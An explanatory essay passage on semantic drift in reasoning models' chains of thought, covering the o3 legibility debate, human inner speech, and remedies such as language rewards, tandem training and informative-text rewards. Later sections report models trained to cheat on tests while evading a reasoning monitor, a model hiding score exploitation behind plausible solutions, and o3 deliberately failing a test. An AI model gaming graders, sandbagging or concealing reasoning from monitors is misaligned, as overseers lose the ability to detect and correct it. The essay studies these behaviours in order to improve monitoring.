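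### The dispute over default drift

Schoen argues that outcome rewards produce semantic drift by default, citing R1-Zero, o3 before its safety training, and Meta's CWM as evidence from three unrelated model families. Schoen doesn't count Claude's readable chains as evidence against this view, because Anthropic has trained some Claude models on the text of their reasoning, and later models may have inherited the style.

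nostalgebraist is struck by how unusual o3's chains of thought are. Those of models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others read much more like ordinary English, although some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Even R1-Zero's chains seem more readable to nostalgebraist than o3's were before its safety training. If training made chains illegible by default, another developer who used a simple recipe and didn't worry about legibility should have ended up with illegible chains too. nostalgebraist thinks readability currently depends more on the starting model and the details of training than on the pressure to solve harder problems.

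Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree less than their argument suggests. Both regard the final version of o3 as an extreme case. Schoen thinks developers could probably limit drift with little effort, and nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models naturally write in perfectly clear English. They mainly disagree about how to interpret the models whose chains of thought are readable.

nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view seems to survive any result. An illegible model supports it, and a legible one can always have had some unknown training that kept it readable. Schoen replies that a model with an undisclosed training history is no evidence either way, and complains that the sceptics keep relying on their own impressions of transcripts instead of updating on measurements.

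Both complaints have some merit, and the amount of undisclosed training determines how much each matters. Suppose outcome rewards always cause noticeable drift unless a developer prevents it. If six developers each had a 50% chance of preventing it, the chance that all six models were readable would be only 1.6%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 53%. Six readable models would therefore be strong evidence against Schoen in the first case and very weak evidence in the second. The six models also wouldn't be independent tests if the developers trained on one another's reasoning.

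Outsiders seldom know whether a lab has trained against a model's chain of thought. In 2025, a commenter on 1a3orn's typology noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI hadn't said whether they did, while OpenAI said that it didn't. Even a lab with a clear policy against it can do it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the reasoning to the reward, and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. OpenAI has also disclosed accidental grading of reasoning, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says only that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct pressure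 on the chain of thought.

Even if we knew that a developer had trained on the text, we wouldn't know how the training had changed it. Rewarding clear writing could make reasoning plainer, but punishing a model for mentioning misconduct could teach it to use vaguer words. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* suggests that such punishment may explain o3's strange reasoning, and notes that OpenAI has never explained that reasoning. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found changes before safety training, which is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, unless the earlier training also put some pressure on the text.

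Outcome rewards can produce mixed languages, gibberish and new word meanings, but the amount varies so much between models that o3 is a poor guide to what usually happens. Semantic drift could still be common, because readers who find other models' reasoning plain might not notice a word like "scoreboard" changing its meaning. Tracing words through saved copies of another developer's model, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3, would be a much better test than reading finished transcripts, provided the developer also disclosed everything its rewards covered.

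## Whether drift can be reversed

People routinely expand condensed inner speech into full sentences, though not always accurately. Developers can also bring a model's reasoning closer to ordinary language again, often with a small loss in performance. Restoring what the words mean is harder, and much of the evidence comes from training that prevented drift rather than reversing it.

### How people expand what they have shortened

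In Fernyhough's account, people of any age can return to fuller speech when a task gets difficult. Someone putting up a shelf may work silently until a piece doesn't fit, then start muttering "no, the long screw goes here".

In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who are already thinking in words can say them aloud with little disturbance to their thinking. People thinking in images have to find the words first, which slows them down but leaves the order of their thoughts unchanged. Asking people to explain their reasons is more likely to change their thinking, because it prompts thoughts they wouldn't otherwise have had. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, whereas explaining tended to improve their performance.

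That is good evidence that people can report their thinking without changing it much, but the reports may be incomplete. Practised skills are especially hard to describe. In 2014, Snyder and colleagues asked 100 skilled typists, who averaged 72 words a minute, to fill in a blank diagram of the keyboard. They placed only about 15 letters correctly. Some of this knowledge may never have been in words, in which case there is no inner speech to expand.

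People also fill gaps by making things up. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. Their explanations were easy to follow but probably wrong. People therefore often reverse drift, but incompletely, and a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone has recovered the original thought.

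### Rewards and examples in ordinary language

Developers can't rely on asking a model for clearer reasoning and have to change its training instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that instructions change a chain of thought far less than they change the final answer.

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward adds the share of words in the target language to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose all four attempts at the question about Sarah's shopping are correct, but two are in English and two are mixed, with 60% English words. The rewards are 2, 2, 1.6 and 1.6, so the English attempts have an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. With an outcome reward alone, all four advantages would be zero and the mixing would persist. The extra reward can therefore move the wording back toward the target language even on problems the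 model already solves reliably.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding this reward left performance in mathematics similar and made performance in coding slightly worse. Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward doesn't specify how large the loss must be, and here it was small. But the reward can't restore a changed meaning, and DeepSeek applied it to a model that had already learned from readable examples, so it mainly prevented language mixing.

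To make those examples, people rewrote some of R1-Zero's filtered chains in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The table shows R1's performance at successive stages of training from the base model, with R1-Zero for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% |
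| Base model after copying the readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% |
| Base model retrained on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

Readable reasoning was compatible with strong performance on AIME. On the other two tests, R1 never matched R1-Zero. Readability may not be the reason, because the two models' training differed in many other ways, and DeepSeek attributes the low scores in the second row to the small number of examples. The table also doesn't show that R1-Zero was repaired, since DeepSeek used that model only as a source of text.

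Later reinforcement learning can undo a developer's choice of language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as GRPO training continued, models went back to reasoning in the language that dominated their pretraining, and their performance in languages with little training text fell sharply. English readers might welcome this change, but it means that wording taught by example may need continued support once outcome rewards resume.

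### Writing with a weaker partner

Conversation keeps people's words usable because someone else has to act on them. Tandem training roughly reproduces this by having the model write each chain with a partner, usually a weaker model, that is no longer being trained. A coin toss decides which model writes next, and the reward depends on whether their joint answer is right. Because the partner never changes, the two can't settle on new meanings together, as the players in Lazaridou and colleagues' games could.

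West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, used this method to remove a model's existing habit. They started with a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on GSM8K's solutions, which repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. Its partner was an ordinary chat version of Llama 2 that didn't use this notation. Within 20 training updates, the share of answers containing the notation fell from 99% to 0%. When the partner worked in another language, such as German or Bulgarian, the trained model also moved towards that language.

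The drift did reverse, and quickly. But the brackets were a recent and superficial habit, and the model could easily have done the sums without them. The trained model stayed more accurate than its partner, which scored 24% alone, but its accuracy may still have fallen from its original 39%. Part of the change may also have come from direct copying, since the original method includes a term that trains the model to imitate its partner's words.

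Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dropped the copying term and tried the method on competition mathematics. Both partners began as the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only one of them learned. The coin toss came at every word boundary, so the frozen copy could take over in the middle of a sentence. In GRPO's update formula, the credit for each token became

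$$c_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if the trained model wrote token } t,\\ 0 & \text{if its partner wrote it.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the trained model starts to write "lamp" for the third cup in the shell game. If its partner gets the next word, the partner has to apply a swap to "lamp" and will probably fail. The trained model can't count on keeping control, because its chance of writing any particular run of ten words is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Jiao and colleagues chose words rather than sentences as the unit because a model could keep control of a longer unit by never ending it.

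The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO plus a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. A problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. In the test with a partner, the two models took turns writing whole reasoning steps. The last column measures how unlikely each token of the trained model's reasoning was under the starting model.

| Training | Problems solved alone | Share of that performance kept with partner | Surprise per token |
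|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best version (step 200) | 55.6% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with strong penalty | 50.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, best version (step 120) | 54.9% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

Tandem training kept nearly all of the gain from GRPO and made the model much easier to work with. The penalty also kept the model close to its starting point, but the model solved fewer problems. A penalty discourages any unusual token, whereas tandem training discourages one mainly when the partner can't continue from it. Stopping GRPO early also made the reasoning more predictable, so the tandem model's shorter training may explain some of its advantage in the last column.

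Jiao and colleagues also looked at the tokens whose frequency ordinary GRPO had shifted furthest from the starting model. They had separately trained a second model from the same start, using tandem training, and in that model 91% of these tokens were closer to their original frequency than in the GRPO model. The figure therefore shows how much drift tandem training avoided, not whether it can reverse drift that has already happened.

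GRPO also produced little drift for tandem training to prevent. The tokens that GRPO made much more common were mostly headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. The surprise scores correspond to perplexities of about 1.14 for GRPO and 1.13 for tandem training, so the starting model could predict the reasoning of both trained models very well. Nothing in this experiment resembled o3's "marinade" passages.

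A partner may continue the work without having understood it. Jiao and colleagues note that the pair could succeed because the partner corrected an error or reasoned partly on its own. If the trained model wrote "The notebook is 16" to mean that the running total is 16, its partner could still copy the 16 into the answer. The attempt would earn full reward, so training would not remove the new meaning. The frozen partner can only succeed or fail at the task, whereas a person could ask what the sentence meant.

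### Rewarding informative text

Another remedy rewards a chain of thought for making the model's output more predictable. For a question $x$, Anwar and colleagues sample $n$ chains $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for chain $i$, with output $o_i$ of length $|o_i|$ tokens, is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right].$$

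Suppose one chain about Sarah's shopping leads to 16 and another leads to 14. The model gives 16 a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, for an average of 0.5. If the output is the single token "16", the first chain's reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. If the model would give 16 the same probability after either chain, the reward is zero, even for a perfectly clear derivation, which limits the method on easy questions.

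The reward doesn't require ordinary language either. Writing "lamp" before 16 and "fish" before 14 would make the output just as predictable. To discourage new codes of this kind, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if the same chain leads to different outputs than it did before this training. The penalty compares the model with its starting version, though, so it would also protect any private meanings the model already had. To restore older meanings, a developer would need to compare the model with a version from before the drift.

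Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less informative. In the first test, they tried to make the reasoning of the GPT-OSS-120B model they had trained to reason briefly more informative again, while keeping at least some of the reduction in length.

| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 56.3% | 80.2% |
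| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, the average score rose from 3.480 to about 3.66, compared with 3.794 before compression. Recovery was weaker on the other two sets, which differ more from the science questions used for training. Rewarding longer chains was also competitive in this test, so when shortening is the problem, letting the model write more may fix much of it.

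Length mattered much less in the second test. The researchers had trained a small Qwen model to write programs that passed the visible tests and to avoid being caught by a monitor reading its reasoning. The model cheated in 86.3% of attempts, mostly by tailoring the program to those tests, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A model rewarded for writing chains of similar length cheated in 64.4% of attempts, and the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating.

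To find out what had changed, Anwar and colleagues gave chains of thought from one version of the model to the other. Most of the improvement came from new chains that the old version would also have turned into correct programs. The model had largely switched to honest solutions, rather than spelling out the reasoning it had previously concealed. This change is useful, but it differs from the reversal in human inner speech, where a person who expands a condensed thought usually gives a fuller version of the same thought.

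More informative text may still omit what a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, break the information that a chain $Z$ gives about an output $O$ into two parts:

$$I(Z;O \mid X) = I(Z;Y \mid X) + I(Z;O \mid X,Y).$$

Here $X$ is the question and $Y$ is the property the monitor is meant to detect, such as cheating. Training increases the total on the left. A chain that revealed more about a program's variable names could raise that total without revealing whether the program cheats. In the researchers' experiments, monitors usually became more accurate as the total rose.

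### When readable text is misleading

The same paper shows how clear writing can hide what a model is doing. The researchers gave a Qwen model hard mathematics problems with flawed scoring that gave any negative number full marks. They also penalised the model when a monitor saw signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then give a negative number. Grading the text for clarity alone would have missed the cheating. Adding the reward for informative text reduced it and made the reasoning more revealing.

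Even well-meant rewriting can make a chain of thought look more trustworthy than it is. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I", because DeepSeek chose examples in that style. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this lifelike style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Someone rewriting a drifted chain might also turn "The notebook is 16" into a fluent sentence about an expensive notebook.

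Late fine-tuning apparently made o3's reasoning less readable. OpenAI's safety training included fine-tuning on chains of thought, which should have kept the model close to readable examples. But according to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were relatively infrequent before this stage and more common in the final model. OpenAI hasn't published a controlled comparison, so some other change late in training could be responsible. R1 shows that fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, but developers should check the result rather than assume that readable examples will produce readable reasoning.

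An apparent improvement during the same stage of training is hard to interpret. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, the share of attempts in which it reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In a test with an impossible coding task, reasoning about graders fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

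Some drifted chains may not have one correct translation. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, one of the researchers compares turning o3's reasoning into one coherent story to "reading tea leaves". In one transcript, o3's reasoning included the idea of failing a test on purpose to show cunning, but also the question of how anyone could tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. It did fail on purpose, but the researchers couldn't establish that the reason it gave was the real one. A tidy rewrite would have to pick one explanation where the original left several open, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers supplied a reason when asked.

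### Going back to an earlier version

Drift is harder to reverse in models than in people for three reasons. People have listeners who correct odd usage every day, but a model in reinforcement learning has none unless the developer supplies something like a tandem partner. Separate training runs can develop different private meanings, as Sullivan and Koller found, so a translator built for one model may fail on another. And a model that copies an older model's reasoning can pick up its habits.

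A model may still be able to help translate its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that a monitor built from the model itself can easily predict what the model will do after a given chain, however strange the wording. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained to hide information in its reasoning was its own best monitor. But a monitor must also recognise and report misbehaviour, and a model that is concealing something may be a poor choice for this.

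Developers can also save a model and return to it later, whereas a person can't go back to the inner speech they had at age seven. Marjanović and colleagues note that DeepSeek did something similar with R1, going back to the base model partway through training and carrying over only filtered examples.

Restoring an earlier version also discards everything the model has learned since. A developer can teach those skills again, but the same rewards may make the wording drift again, perhaps in a different direction. The developer also needs to know when the drift began, and changes of meaning are hard to date. Even a base model may have picked up habits from another company's models. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

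On this evidence, changes to surface features are the easiest to reverse. Developers have removed a notation within 20 updates and kept reasoning mostly in one language with little downside. They have also recovered part of the content lost to compression by accepting longer chains. None of these experiments showed that ordinary words regain their old meanings after a model has started using them differently.

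Developers could run that experiment with saved versions of a model. They could take a version that uses "scoreboard" for its grader and pair it with a tandem partner saved before the change, on tasks where the partner would go wrong if it took the word literally. If the drifted model went back to writing "grader", they could then remove the partner, resume ordinary outcome rewards and see how long the old usage lasted.
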